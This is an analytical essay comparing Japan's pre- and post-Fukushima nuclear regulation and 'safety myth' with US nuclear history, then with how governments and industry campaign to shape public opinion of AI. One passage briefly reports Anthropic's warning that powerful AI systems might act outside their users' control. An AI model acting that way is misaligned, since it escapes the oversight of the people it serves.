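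Courts have also cleared TEPCO's executives. On 5 March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of Muto and another former vice-president, Ichiro Takekuro, on charges of professional negligence resulting in death and injury. It found that the 2002 warning was not reliable enough for them to realistically foresee a tsunami higher than the site's 10-metre elevation. On 6 June 2025 the Tokyo High Court overturned a judgment that had ordered four former executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen. It also held that they could not have foreseen the tsunami.

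These rulings give limited support to the technical-error explanation. A judge needs firmer evidence to punish a manager or make him pay damages than a regulator needs to require watertight doors, because safety rules exist partly to guard against dangers that experts still disagree about.

### The American dual mandate

The United States is the closest comparison, because it started Atoms for Peace and gave its regulator a dual mandate. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to encourage private nuclear power and protect the public from its dangers, while the AEC continued making nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later replaced the AEC as regulator. The NRC's *History* explains that the AEC tried to ensure safety without "excessive requirements that would inhibit the growth of the industry".

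The AEC promoted reactors at home as well as abroad. It gave away a series of booklets called "Understanding the Atom" and supported travelling demonstrations in schools. But in the early years the AEC did little to impose safety standards and often gave in to what the industry preferred, according to *Thomas R. Wellock. Safe Enough?* (Hamblin, 2023), a review of a history of accident risk.

The AEC's handling of accident studies was similar in some ways to Japan's. Wellock (2021), the NRC's official historian, describes it in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. In 1957 Congress was considering a law on compensation for nuclear accidents and asked for an estimate of the damage one could cause. Scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory calculated that the worst accident could kill 3,400 people and cause 7 billion dollars of property damage. Based on a poll of experts, the AEC put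 the chance at around one in a million per reactor each year, but admitted that nobody knew the true figure.

The AEC published that study, whereas Japanese officials hid their own 1959 damage estimate for 40 years. Japanese power companies also accepted unlimited liability for accidents. Acton and Hibbs report that the companies apparently asked for this to show people near the plants how confident they were.

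The AEC was less open the second time. In 1964 Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy asked for an update, and the new results were worse because reactors had grown. Energy Central's *Finally! Risk Analysis of Nuclear Power Generation (maybe)* quotes figures of up to 45,000 deaths and a disaster area the size of Pennsylvania. The AEC hoped that a low probability would put these numbers in context. But a contractor working from very limited data could say only that a major accident was no more likely than one in every 500 years of reactor operation. For the 1,000 reactors that planners imagined, that would allow:

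1,000 ÷ 500 = 2 major accidents a year

A second method gave odds so low that a reactor running since the time of the dinosaurs might have had one accident. The AEC's staff considered the estimates useless, and the commission did not publish the update. WISE International, an anti-nuclear group, says the AEC withheld it for fear of more opposition to new reactors. Wellock stresses that the AEC could not calculate the probability of an accident, but he also wrote in his book that the commission chose to "suppress" the results. The two explanations are compatible, since publishing frightening consequences without a reassuring probability would have alarmed people.

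The American nuclear industry had its own version of the safety myth. In the late 1960s its trade association argued against research into extreme accidents because "a major meltdown would not be permitted to occur". General Electric put the chance that a reactor would fail to shut down when needed at less than one in 400 trillion. Stephen Hanauer, an AEC adviser, called the estimate "nonsense" and told his superiors that the company was using "fake probabilities". Outside experts put the chance between one in 100 and one in 10,000.

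### Why the Americans split their regulator

People outside the AEC gradually made its position untenable. A new environmental law took effect in 1970, and that year President Nixon created the Environmental Protection Agency, which began questioning the AEC's claim that the worst accidents were too unlikely to consider. In 1971 a federal court ordered the AEC to examine a wider range of hazards before licensing plants. Nixon then appointed commissioners from outside the nuclear establishment. When the AEC held hearings on emergency cooling in 1972, opponents accused it of silencing a staff member who disagreed with it.

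Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska had meanwhile asked for the unpublished accident study. The AEC refused, but promised him a new one. In 1973 the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, forced the AEC to release the old study under the freedom of information law. On 11 October 1974 President Ford signed the law that broke up the AEC. The NRC and a separate energy research agency opened on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025).

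Safety was only one reason for the split. The White House and members of Congress also wanted a large new agency for energy research. Rival congressional committees wanted some of the Joint Committee's power, and this rivalry gave the AEC's critics allies.

Japan also reformed its regulation in the 1970s, but in the opposite direction. In 1978 it gave the licensing of commercial plants to MITI, the ministry that promoted nuclear power. *Government Credible Commitment to the Nuclear Power Industry* (2001) asks why opposition hurt the industry so much more in the United States than in Japan, France and other countries with similar protests. Linda Cohen, Mathew McCubbins and Frances Rosenbluth had proposed an answer in 1995. According to *Cohen, McCubbins, and Rosenbluth*, a set of student notes on Wikisum, American courts, state commissions and legislators could each stop a project, while in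 Japan only the ruling Liberal Democratic Party could. The party could therefore promise a power company not to change its mind halfway through construction.

They were explaining why Japan kept building reactors, but their argument also applies to its weak safety regulation. American critics could take the AEC to court, go to a rival committee or demand its papers, while Japanese critics had fewer options. Kingston (2012), in *Mismanaging Risk and the Fukushima Nuclear Crisis*, recalls that the nuclear chemist Jinzaburo Takagi warned in 1995 that a meltdown could occur if emergency cooling and backup generators failed together. Takagi had helped found a group that published regular reports on reactor safety, but nobody was required to respond to them. Residents had lost all their lawsuits over plant licences, and Japan's national disclosure law did not take effect until 2001.

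Fishing cooperatives and towns in Japan stopped about 40 attempts to build nuclear plants. They could block new reactors, but they couldn't make owners improve old ones.

One-party rule doesn't fully explain the failure, though. Taiwan was also under one-party rule in the 1970s, when it built the Chinshan plant to nearly the same design as two of the reactors that melted down at Fukushima. It put the plant 12 metres above the sea, with extra generators at 22 metres. And when the Liberal Democrats lost power in Japan in 2009, the new government left NISA inside METI and planned more reactors.

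Splitting the AEC did not solve everything either. The accident at Three Mile Island happened four years after the NRC opened. Some European experts told Acton and Hibbs that the Fukushima reactors would probably have met American rules on power cuts. But an American expert thought the equipment that US plants added after the September 2001 attacks might have saved the Fukushima reactors.

### Cause, amplifier or by-product?

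The exhibitions and newspaper campaigns of the 1950s were probably not a necessary cause of the weak oversight. The Diet had voted for a reactor before they began, and Japan was short of fuel regardless. Even without the campaigns, MITI would very likely have regulated the plants and had too few engineers to do it. TEPCO cut down the bluff at Fukushima Daiichi to save money. France also promoted nuclear power but required its plants to waterproof their emergency equipment, so promotion does not lead to weak regulation everywhere.

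The promotion seems to have begun as a by-product of the desire for reactors. Politicians, officials and companies wanted reactors, so they reassured the public and left regulation with a ministry that shared their aims. APLN's *Fukushima*, an article from a disarmament network, similarly describes public fear of the atom as a barrier that these groups needed to overcome.

But once they had promised complete safety, visible improvements became awkward, which worsened the failings that money, ministry design and poor expertise had already produced. The promise affected emergency planning more than the sea wall. Without it, Japan would probably have had better evacuation plans in March 2011, but the plant might well have flooded anyway.

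## Did nuclear oversight in Japan become independent after 2011?

Regulation became stricter after the 2011 accident, once nobody could believe the promise of complete safety. This is what we would expect if the promise had held regulation back. But only 18 months after the accident, the Diet removed the regulator from METI and gave it new legal powers. Either reform could have produced the improvement, so the years since 2011 are only a partial test of whether the promise had held regulation back.

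Sekiya's *Risk Communication for Radiation Hazards*, part of a private inquiry held ten years after the 2011 accident, describes how distrust spread from nuclear engineers to radiation researchers, meteorologists and whole universities. In the village of Iitate, an adviser to Fukushima prefecture gave a reassuring lecture about radiation on 25 March 2011. A few weeks later, the government decided to evacuate the whole village.

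### What changed in September 2012

The prime minister appoints the chairman and four commissioners of the new regulator, the NRA, for five years with the consent of both houses of the Diet. The law bars anyone employed by a nuclear company from these posts. Unlike NISA, the NRA issues licences itself. The law also discourages NRA staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power, but most of the first staff came from the bodies that the NRA replaced.

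The Diet also gave the NRA a power that NISA had lacked, to apply new standards to existing plants ("backfitting") and stop any that do not meet them. The NRA's July 2013 standards made severe-accident measures compulsory and required much stronger protection against earthquakes and tsunamis.

By then almost every reactor in Japan was already idle, which reversed the companies' incentives. Before the accident, a company that admitted it needed a sea wall risked a shutdown, but afterwards it had to build the wall before it could restart its reactors. Some of the improvement since 2011 may therefore have little to do with the NRA's independence.

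Emergency planning changed at least as much. In October 2012 the NRA extended the emergency zone around each plant from 10 to 30 kilometres. It also adopted the kind of 5-kilometre zone for early evacuation that NISA had objected to in 2006. According to Kyodo, the larger zones covered 4.8 million people in 21 prefectures, up from 15 prefectures. The NRA's own projections showed that radiation beyond 30 kilometres could reach evacuation levels at some plants, but Shunichi Tanaka, its first chairman, said 30 kilometres was enough.

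The law did not make an evacuation plan a condition for restarting a reactor, though. Tanaka expected restarts to be difficult without one, but local governments write the plans and the NRA does not have to approve them. In 2021 a court in Mito barred the Tokai-2 plant from operating because the evacuation plans around it were inadequate.

The NRA has since revised its advice on sheltering indoors, according to the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum. The government will now decide around the third day whether people should stay inside. Shinsuke Yamanaka, the current chairman, said the NRA had considered psychological stress and the harm unplanned evacuation caused in 2011. By March 2020, Fukushima prefecture had counted 2,301 deaths related to the earthquake and the evacuation, none of them from direct exposure to radiation, according to Asia Pacific Initiative's *10-year Investigation Commission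 on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident*.

### The NRA's first decade

By 2020, nine reactors had restarted and the NRA had approved six more. The NRA had also shown that it would stop a running reactor. Its standards gave each plant five years from the approval of its construction plans to build a backup control facility in case of a terrorist attack. In 2019 the companies asked for more time and the NRA refused. Both reactors at the Sendai plant in Kyushu missed the deadline and had to shut down in 2020. NISA, by contrast, had let TEPCO postpone its earthquake reports by more than six years.

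The NRA eventually became firm with TEPCO too. In 2017 it approved the company's plan to restart two reactors at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, on the Sea of Japan coast. It then emerged that a worker had entered the control room with a colleague's identity card and that many of the plant's intruder sensors had failed. From April 2021 to December 2023, the NRA banned TEPCO from moving nuclear fuel at the plant, which made a restart impossible.

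Courts became another check, and judges halted several reactors that the NRA had approved, including one at Ikata.

In those years, most of the public opposed restarts, so strict decisions were popular. We can only tell whether the NRA would resist the government and the industry from what it did when opinion changed.

### Public opinion and the return of promotion

The Asahi Shimbun has polled the public regularly since the accident.

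| Date | Proposal | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2011 | Phase out nuclear power gradually and eventually end it | 74% | 14% |
| March 2014 | Restart idle reactors | 28% | 59% |
| February 2022 | Restart idle reactors | 38% | 47% |
| February 2023 | Restart idle reactors | 51% | 42% |

The first row can't be compared directly with the others, because someone who wanted a gradual phase-out could also accept some restarts. Support for restarts rose 13 points between 2022 and 2023, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine pushed up fuel prices. The public had reacted similarly to the oil crisis of 1979. ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that opinion is still divided and that acceptance is growing as conflict in the Middle East makes fuel more expensive.

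Niigata prefecture, where the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant is located, published a survey of residents in October 2025. About 60 per cent did not think the conditions for restarting the plant had been met, and nearly 70 per cent were worried about TEPCO running it.

Government policy, like national opinion, moved back toward nuclear power. In 2012 the government aimed to end nuclear power in the 2030s, but the Liberal Democrats returned to office that December and dropped the goal. In May 2023 the Diet passed a law that made using nuclear power a responsibility of the state and let old reactors run longer. The energy plan of February 2025 left out an earlier commitment to depend on nuclear power as little as possible, and aimed for it to supply about 20 per cent of electricity in 2040. World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026) quotes the plan's promise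 to "make maximum use of nuclear power". Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's government has since tried to speed up restarts.

### How the NRA responded

The 2023 law also took a decision away from the NRA. Since 2012 a reactor could run for 40 years, plus one extension of up to 20 years that the NRA had to approve. Under the new law METI approves extensions, and a company may leave out time that the reactor spent shut down for safety reviews or court orders. A reactor that stood idle for 12 years could therefore run until it was 72:

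60 + 12 = 72 years

The NRA must still inspect every reactor after 30 years and at least once a decade after that, and it can refuse permission to continue. Most of its commissioners held that how long to use a reactor was a question of energy policy, which a safety regulator should leave to others. But Akira Ishiwatari, a geologist and one of the five commissioners, voted against the new inspection rules in February 2023. He saw no new scientific finding behind the change and pointed out that the longer the NRA spent on a careful review, the older the reactor would be when it ran. The commissioners approved the rules by four votes to one, though it was unusual for the NRA to settle such an important matter by majority vote.

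In November 2024 the NRA for the first time rejected an application to restart a reactor, the second unit at Tsuruga on the Sea of Japan coast. The NRA could not rule out that a fault under the reactor building might move in an earthquake. The owner, the Japan Atomic Power Company, had rewritten descriptions of rock samples in its application, and the NRA had twice suspended the review.

The rejection is the best evidence that the NRA is independent, because it came when the government was promoting nuclear power again and public fear had eased. The NRA made the company prove that the site was safe, and in 2024 it treated disagreement about a fault as a reason to refuse. TEPCO's managers had used scientific disagreement about tsunamis to justify waiting in 2008. The NRA has formally rejected only one reactor while 15 have restarted, but that count leaves out the many old reactors that companies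 scrapped instead of paying for the upgrades.

The NRA has been more accommodating about deadlines. On 26 August 2026 it announced that the five years for building an anti-terrorism facility would run from the start of a reactor's operation instead of from approval of the construction plans. The Thai news agency InfoQuest (2026) reported that this meant the second reactor at Onagawa would not have to stop in December. *Japan verlängert die Fristen für Anti-Terror-Anlagen in Atomkraftwerken* (Ziegler, 2026) also presents the extension as a way to avoid a shutdown. The NRA had refused a similar request in 2019, when most of the public opposed restarts. A single reversal can have many causes, but we would expect one like this if the NRA's earlier strictness had depended partly on public opinion.

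TEPCO restarted a reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in 2026, its first since the accident. Yamaguchi's *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws* (2026) reported in June that it was back in operation. The plant's other approved reactor, unit 7, will start more than a year late because its anti-terrorism facility is behind schedule, according to Haberler's *Japonya'da Kaşiwazaki-Kariwa 7. reaktörün faaliyeti bir yıldan fazla gecikecek* (2026). In November TEPCO disclosed that some concrete in both reactors' anti-terrorism facilities had set unevenly.

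Evacuation preparations are further behind. Before Niigata prefecture agreed to the restart, it asked the national government for assurances on seven points. 日本時事新聞's *柏崎刈羽原発の再稼働で新潟県が確認した7項目* (2026) describes the progress report that the prefecture received on 20 November. Work had begun on 24 of about 50 planned indoor shelters, but none of the improvements planned at 88 places on evacuation roads had been finished. A reactor was already running, and the law did not require the road improvements to be finished first.

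### The falsified earthquake data at Hamaoka

Chubu Electric's Hamaoka plant stands on the Pacific coast, where seismologists expect a very large earthquake. The company applied in 2014 and 2015 to restart two of its reactors. It had to estimate the strongest shaking the plant might experience, because the NRA would judge the buildings and equipment against that estimate.

In 2019 Chubu told the NRA that it calculated 20 possible earthquake waves for each case, using different assumptions, and chose the one closest to the average as the "representative wave". Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026) explains that its staff chose the wave they wanted first and then picked 19 others that would make it the closest to the average. Suppose that 20 honestly chosen waves would have an average strength of 100, but the staff want to submit 85. They run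 the calculation many times and keep 19 results that average about 85, so the wave they wanted is now closest to the average, as Chubu said it would be.

In 2023 the NRA judged the company's estimate "generally appropriate", according to Nuclear Engineering International's *hamaoka safety review suspended*. The NRA learned about the fraud only in February 2025, from an outside informant. Whistleblowers had complained internally in 2019 and 2021, but senior managers dismissed their concerns.

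The NRA asked Chubu for documents and an explanation, and the company admitted misconduct that December. In January 2026 the NRA ordered a detailed report and paused the review. WISE International (2026) quotes Yamanaka calling the fabrication "an act of betrayal", and reports that the NRA began checking other companies for similar misconduct. In July the NRA's secretariat found that Chubu had overwritten data after the investigation began. "We suspect there was a cover-up," Yamanaka told reporters, according to Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Suspected of N-Plant Data Fraud Cover-Up* (2026).

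A committee of outside lawyers reported to Chubu in September that it had found misconduct in at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments. The other 17 lacked enough documentation to judge. The falsification had begun by about 2012. The committee did not link the president or the chairman directly to it, but found that top management had harshly reprimanded the team working on the restart over how long the review was taking. Both men resigned, and Chubu withdrew its applications but plans to apply again.

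In late November Chubu Electric sent METI's minister an improvement plan and announced penalties for seven former executives (*Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal*, 2026). On 1 December Xinhua cited Japanese press reports that the NRA's secretariat had put the case in the most serious of its four categories. The NRA is expected to penalise Chubu by the end of the year.

The NRA's response was tougher than MITI's had been to TEPCO's falsified inspection records in 2000. But both times an informant, not the regulator's own reviewers, exposed the fraud. According to Shimbun Akahata (2026), the Communist Party's newspaper, the committee found that the people involved at Chubu had most feared the NRA checking their results with its own calculations, and that such checks would have prevented some of the fraud. The newspaper was reporting a question in the Diet by Kotaro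 Tatsumi, a party member.

Tatsumi asked Yamanaka to start making such checks. Yamanaka refused, though he said the NRA was considering whether to make companies keep important data traceable. Traceable data would help investigators after a tip-off, but would do less to deter a company that expects nobody to look. The NRA could deter companies without repeating every calculation, since they would not know which ones it would pick.

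Tatsumi then asked for the charts attached to one of Yamanaka's answers, and the NRA's secretariat sent him versions that a staff member had remade with AI to sharpen a blurred image. The first version contained unreadable characters. The second showed acceleration on an axis that should have shown velocity, and its curves differed in shape from the originals. Shimbun Akahata reports that Yamanaka apologised to the Diet on 3 December and said that using AI in this way was not appropriate.

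None of this suggests that the NRA wanted to protect Chubu. It had the legal power to refuse the application, but for years it relied on the company's numbers. A regulator that has no role in promoting an industry still depends on that industry for information.

### Has the safety myth returned?

In *Creating the "shape of this country"*, the conclusion of the ten-year inquiry, Suzuki warns of "a new 'safety myth'". He compares the NRA to a teacher who sets homework. The NRA lists what a plant must have, the company supplies it, and everyone then treats the plant as safe. People used to hear that an accident could not happen, and now they hear that the plant has passed the strictest standards in the world. Either way, they may conclude there is nothing left to worry about.

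He thinks this approach leaves Japan exposed to risks the NRA has not thought of. Power company executives told the inquiry that once a plant met the requirements, neither the companies nor the NRA saw a need to go further. Local governments likewise treat evacuation plans as documents to complete. Suzuki would prefer the NRA to set goals, such as preventing harm to residents, and let companies work out, in regular discussion with the regulator, how to meet them.

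He also argues that the NRA's independence has turned into isolation. George Apostolakis, a former American nuclear regulator, told the inquiry that the NRA "had to show that they were truly independent, so they isolated themselves". Tanaka defended the NRA's practice of talking to companies only in public. He said that private meetings would make the public suspicious and that in open ones the companies "couldn't say anything peculiar". The NRA may not always have kept to this rule. Suzuki cautiously cites press reports that commissioners settled a policy on volcanic ash with officials in private before discussing it in public.

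Some of this criticism serves the industry. Apostolakis also complained that the NRA's rules were so expensive that they were "killing the industry", which is a different problem from complacency. The Hamaoka case partly supports Suzuki's argument, because the NRA accepted false information from Chubu, as his homework comparison would predict. But a system of goals and private discussion would depend even more on companies being honest, and Chubu had lied to the NRA about its method in an official review meeting.

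*Structural Ignorance of Expertise in Nuclear Safety Controversies* (2021) makes a more technical criticism. It finds that risk assessment remains separate from safety decisions, and compares it to "toppings" on the existing rules. Engineers can estimate how likely each chain of failures at a plant is, which shows them which weaknesses matter most. The NRA requires companies to do this, but when it reviews their severe-accident measures, it uses the results only to look for important kinds of accident missing from its own list. It judges the measures themselves against a set of specified accidents. METI oversees companies' voluntary use of risk estimates to go beyond the rules. At some plants, voluntary improvements and compliance are even handled by different departments.

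The study suggests that the NRA fears critics would accuse it of being captured again if it relaxed a rule, even when risk estimates show that the rule is unnecessary. This fear is less dangerous than the old fear of admitting that plants had been unsafe, since it usually leaves a rule in place. But it can keep engineers busy with the wrong risks.

The NRA replies that the methods are still incomplete and immature. This objection is reasonable, because the industry used incomplete estimates to reassure people before 2011. The study accepts that such calculations tend to look more complete than they are, but it also finds that the NRA has used small probabilities to reassure people. In 2013 the NRA took up the safety goals that its predecessor had shelved and added a target limiting how often an accident should release a large amount of caesium. It then cited this target as evidence that upgrades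 at restarting plants were sufficient.

The NRA did not open its discussion of the goals to the public. One of its officials told a local meeting that it had set them "from a purely scientific and technical standpoint" and that they had "nothing to do with social acceptance". This fits the NRA's guiding principles, which commit it to making decisions based on scientific and technical information alone, free from outside pressure. But how much risk residents should have to accept depends on values as well as on scientists' estimates of how likely an accident is.

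The NRA made a similar choice about SPEEDI, a computer system for predicting where radioactive material would spread. The government did not use its charts to guide the evacuation in 2011, and the official inquiries disagreed about whether they would have helped. In 2016 a council of ministers said that prefectures could use such predictions if they wished. Five days later the NRA ruled them out for emergency decisions, because nobody can know in advance when a damaged reactor will leak or how much. The NRA then stopped paying for the system, and the terminals were removed from prefectural offices. The study accepts the technical objection but argues that the predictions could still have been useful for planning drills and showing residents what an accident might look like.

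In July 2014, when the NRA found that the Sendai reactors met its standards, Tanaka told reporters that he would not say they were safe. This is the strongest evidence that the NRA had not simply revived the old promise. But the government's energy plan from that April had promised to restart reactors once the NRA confirmed they met the world's most stringent standards, and ministers went on to describe such reactors as confirmed safe.

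## How do governments and companies try to shape public opinion of AI?

American officials who promote AI mostly promise prosperity, jobs and victory over China, rather than telling the public that AI is safe. When people object to data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models, officials make promises about taxes and electricity bills. Unlike Japanese officials, they have not ruled out accidents, but voters can check these promises against their own bills.

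### What the US government has promised

The fullest statement of American AI policy is the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025). In its introduction, three senior officials forecast an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance "all at once", along with "a new golden age of human flourishing", and compared the contest over AI to the space race. Semafor's *Trump is betting his presidency on AI. Can he sell it?* reports that Trump had not campaigned on AI, and that the White House and many Washington Democrats settled on a space race with China as the message.

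Besides promoting AI, the plan calls for research into how to control AI systems, better ways of testing them, and monitoring for unforeseen risks. But the officials also treated public doubt as an obstacle. They wrote that slow adoption was holding AI back more than any lack of good models. They attributed the slow adoption partly to "distrust or lack of understanding of the technology", and also to complicated regulation and a shortage of clear standards for managing risk. They wanted a "try-first" culture across American industry.

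These causes need different remedies. A lesson may help somebody who doesn't understand AI. A hospital that distrusts an AI system because nobody has set a standard for testing it needs the standard, and urging its doctors to try the system first would be the wrong way round. (The plan does ask for national standards in health care and other fields.)

The officials also promised that AI would help Americans by "complementing their work—not replacing it". In the same document, they asked government statisticians to study how AI affects employment, including how many jobs it displaces. If the statisticians find heavy losses, they will have to contradict the White House's promise. Japan's regulators were in a similar position whenever they found a weakness in a plant that residents had been told was safe.

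### Teaching people to use AI, and persuading them to trust it

Some government programmes do teach people about AI. One is the Presidential AI Challenge, a school competition. IANS's *AI Must Be Demystified* (2026) reports that tens of thousands of students took part and produced more than 2,500 projects on problems such as public safety. At an awards ceremony for the competition in June 2026, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, called AI "a magical technology" that "can and needs to be demystified". The government's AI website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, has pages on education and the competition next to a promise of a "new Golden Age".

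Teaching people about AI can conflict with raising their confidence in it. A pupil who learns to check a chatbot's answers becomes a better judge of AI but may trust it less. A teacher would count that as a success, but someone running a campaign to raise confidence would not. Japan's nuclear promoters blurred the same two aims in their school films and seminars. The number of students who enter a competition shows how many people a programme reached, but testing what they learned about AI's failures would better show whether it taught them anything.

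Other governments have set targets for AI use or training. Japan's Diet passed an AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and in December the cabinet adopted a plan to raise the share of people who use AI to 50 per cent and eventually to 80 per cent. China's government announced in August 2025 that it wanted the use of AI agents and smart devices to pass 70 per cent by 2027. In June 2025, Britain's government agreed with technology companies to train 7.5 million workers in AI skills by 2030. None of these targets measures trust, since people may use AI only because their employers expect it. But officials who have to meet a target for use have a reason to treat doubt about AI as a problem to remove, even if it is justified.

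### How the White House answered the data-centre backlash

By early 2026, the American debate had shifted from AI in general to data centres. Trump's State of the Union address that February mentioned AI only three times in 107 minutes, as Kliger (2026) notes in *What Trump Did and Didn’t Say About AI*. Two mentions were in passing, and in the other Trump announced a "ratepayer protection pledge", under which big technology companies would have to cover the power needs of their new data centres.

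Some state governors made the same case. Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, also pressed data centres to buy or generate their own electricity. Bloomberg Government's *Push to Make US Voters Love AI* (2026) reported in April that this was not winning over sceptics and might give them a new worry, because data centres that generate their own electricity need power plants.

Trump became blunter in August. He told a White House audience that if he were a mayor he would "absolutely want" a data centre for the jobs and taxes. Fortune (2026) observed that no candidate of either party was using that message in a competitive race. On 31 August Trump posted that communities should refuse data centres only if they wanted to be "backwards and poor", and urged them to "let Data Reign". According to Axios' *Let data reign* (2026), even his supporters reacted with confusion and frustration.

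In September the administration also ran a campaign of internet memes. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) reports that it targeted effective altruists, members of a philanthropic movement in which many people want to reduce the risks of AI. Near the end of the month Trump hosted the heads of AI companies. *Trump hosts tech executives as administration doubles down on AI* (Huo, 2026) describes him promoting a new government AI tool as concern about the technology grew. That day he also said that he and the company leaders had signed an accord providing for internal and external reviews of AI, which he presented as self-policing (AP, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord came closest to an assurance of safety, and it depended on the companies. Earlier polling suggests that voters would be hard to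 convince. In July 2023, 82 per cent of American voters agreed that technology executives could not be trusted to regulate their own industry.

### Who pays for the industry's campaigns

The AI industry's largest political group is Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but cannot give money to candidates. It started in August 2025 with $100 million in backing. Its main sponsors are OpenAI president Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to Fortune (2025). It supports candidates in both parties who are friendly to the industry and opposes those it thinks are holding the industry back.

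| Group | Backers | Money | Main message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future and affiliates | Greg and Anna Brockman, Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz | More than $140 million raised by April 2026 | AI brings abundance, and one federal law should replace state laws |
| Build American AI | Offshoot of Leading the Future, need not name its donors | About $50 million in hand in August 2026 | Federal rules; data centres bring jobs and lower taxes |
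| Innovation Council | Started by Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff | $100 million campaign | Trump's AI policies will help America win the race |
| Public First Action and its PACs | Anthropic and other donors | More than $80 million raised by June 2026 | The most powerful AI needs binding safeguards |
| Guardrails Alliance | AI workers and teachers' unions | Not given | Make AI companies' political money toxic |

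The sums come from five reports: Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026) and *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026); MediaPost's *Group Initiates $100M Ad Campaign Promoting Trump's AI Agenda*; and, for many of the donors, Gage's *The AI Factions* (2026). These sums can't be added together, because affiliates may share money and the money planned for a campaign may not all have been spent.

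Build American AI began in October 2025. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reports that the group runs advertisements about issues instead of candidates. The group also spent almost half a million dollars on what it called a grassroots movement. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found that this was a mailing list built mostly through paid advertisements. The list doesn't show that anybody was organising before the group spent this money, though people who clicked on the advertisements may well agree with them.

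In August 2026 the group turned to data centres, starting in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. The investor Gavin Baker had made the industry's case in more detail, and Nvidia's chief executive helped spread it. Baker argued that newer data centres can recycle their cooling water and that the law should require them to. Special tariffs can make them pay for the power stations and lines they need. He also pointed to Quincy, a town in Washington state where data centres make up more than half of the local property-tax base. Such income matters to a small town, but it also gives the town's leaders a reason not to ask difficult questions, as it did in Okuma.

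Unlike Trump's posts, Baker's argument addresses residents' complaints. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists complaints about water, electricity demand, noise, land and pressure on local grids.

### Groups that campaign on AI's dangers

Public First, founded a few months after Leading the Future to oppose it, also takes money from an AI company. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave Public First's nonprofit arm, Public First Action, $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Three weeks before the second gift, Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million, so its total probably passed $100 million.

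When Anthropic (2026) announced the first donation, it wrote that AI would bring "enormous benefits" but that criminals were already using it to automate cyberattacks, and that powerful systems might act outside their users' control. By July it wanted more than transparency. In the second announcement, Anthropic (2026) called for independent testing and for governments to be able to slow or block a model that posed a serious risk of catastrophe. It described the donation as a way of raising the "salience" of the debate, openly stating that it wants to influence what the public thinks about. In the same text, it also promised a century of scientific progress in a decade.

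Anthropic barred Public First Action from using either gift to influence elections. This restriction matters less than it seems to, because a group with funding for its educational work can raise other money for campaigns. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to the network.

Public First has also presented itself as fighting "Big Tech". Transformer points out that its only disclosed donor at the time was Anthropic, a technology company worth $380 billion. The industry's side argues that regulation protects companies that are already large, which would include Anthropic. But Anthropic's proposals would bind Anthropic too, so it is hard to judge its motives from the donations alone. In 1950s Japan, by contrast, the companies that wanted to sell reactors did not fund any campaign about the dangers of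 reactors.

Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together take a different position from Public First. Gage calls the two groups populists because they object mainly to who controls AI. Tomorrow Together's leaders include a veteran of Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign.

Supporters of data centres say that opposition to them is manufactured. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Stop foreign interests from stealing America’s AI future* cites an American Energy Institute report that more than $39 million from European billionaires and foundations went to groups fighting data centres. The money may well have helped these groups organise, but it is a poor explanation for opposition as widespread as the polls show, which includes more than half of Republicans.

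### What the polls record

Polls on AI can seem to contradict each other because their questions are about different things. The older figures in the table come from *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a review of surveys in the United States and Britain. The Gallup figure comes from *Can Trump Save Public Perception of Data Centers?* (Mitchell, 2026).

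| Date | Who answered | Opinion | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Americans | AI will do equal amounts of harm and good | 46% |
| August 2023 | Americans | More concerned than excited about the growing use of AI | 52% |
| October 2023 | Americans | The risks of AI outweigh the benefits | 49% |
| October 2023 | Britons | The risks of AI outweigh the benefits | 48% |
| Early 2025 | Americans | Fairly or very worried that their own type of work will be automated in their lifetime | 31% |
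| Early 2025 | Britons | Same question | 28% |
| May 2026 (Gallup) | Americans | Oppose building data centres in their community | About 70% |
| Reported August 2026 (Annenberg) | Americans | Oppose a new data centre in their community | 61% |
| October 2026 (Bowling Green State University) | Ohioans | Favour a temporary ban on building data centres | 71% |

The answers a poll offers make a big difference to its results. In the October 2023 survey, 48 per cent of Britons thought the risks outweighed the benefits and 38 per cent thought the opposite. In another British survey that August, only 25 per cent expected the effects to be negative overall, and 14 per cent expected them to be positive. Many people hold no firm view until a pollster makes them choose. A campaigner on either side could therefore mislead people by quoting an accurate figure.

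Polls that repeat the same question are more useful. The share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited rose from 38 per cent in December 2022 to 52 per cent in August 2023, and the share who felt sceptical about AI rose 8 points between December 2024 and March 2025. Both changes happened before Leading the Future and Public First existed, so neither side's advertising can have caused them. The public was already turning against the industry when its campaigners began work.

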